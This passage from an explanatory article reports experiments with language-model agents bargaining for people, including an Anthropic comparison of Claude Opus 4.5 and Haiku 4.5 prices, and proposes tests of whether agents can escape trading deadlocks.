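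Anthropic also ran three markets whose deals nobody carried out. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got \$2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid \$2.45 less as a buyer. These are large differences in a market where the median price was \$12. The price differences only moved money between people. The extra deals may have increased the total gain, but some may have replaced deals that other people would have made.

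People did not notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these two markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

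One agent bought its client a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly, but a second snowboard is worth much less to someone who already has one.

### How to tell a deadlock from a missed trade

A researcher who knows how the agents rank all bundles can check the final allocation directly. If two agents could still make a trade that both prefer, they missed it. If no pair could gain by trading but a larger group could, the agents are in the kind of deadlock that Lü describes.

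The market for the camera, the lens and the book would be a good test of language-model agents. Researchers could give them Ada's, Ben's and Cleo's rankings and start them from each of the 27 possible allocations. Agents who keep making mutually beneficial trades get stuck only if they start from Lü's allocation, so an inefficient result from any of the other 26 would be the agents' failure, provided they had enough time. If the agents escaped from Lü's allocation by trading in pairs, at least one of them must have accepted a temporary loss, and their messages might show whether it did so deliberately.

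Researchers could run each case many times, both with public and with private rankings. The difference in results would measure how much the agents lose by not knowing what others would accept, or by hiding what they would accept themselves. None of the experiments above did this. Most gave the agents dollar values and let them pay with money, which prevents many of the deadlocks that agents with only rankings can face.

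Researchers could also easily repeat the test with newer models than those in most of these experiments. A more capable model may not be a better trader. In the double auctions, for example, GPT-5.4 mini came closer to an efficient allocation than GPT-5.4 did.
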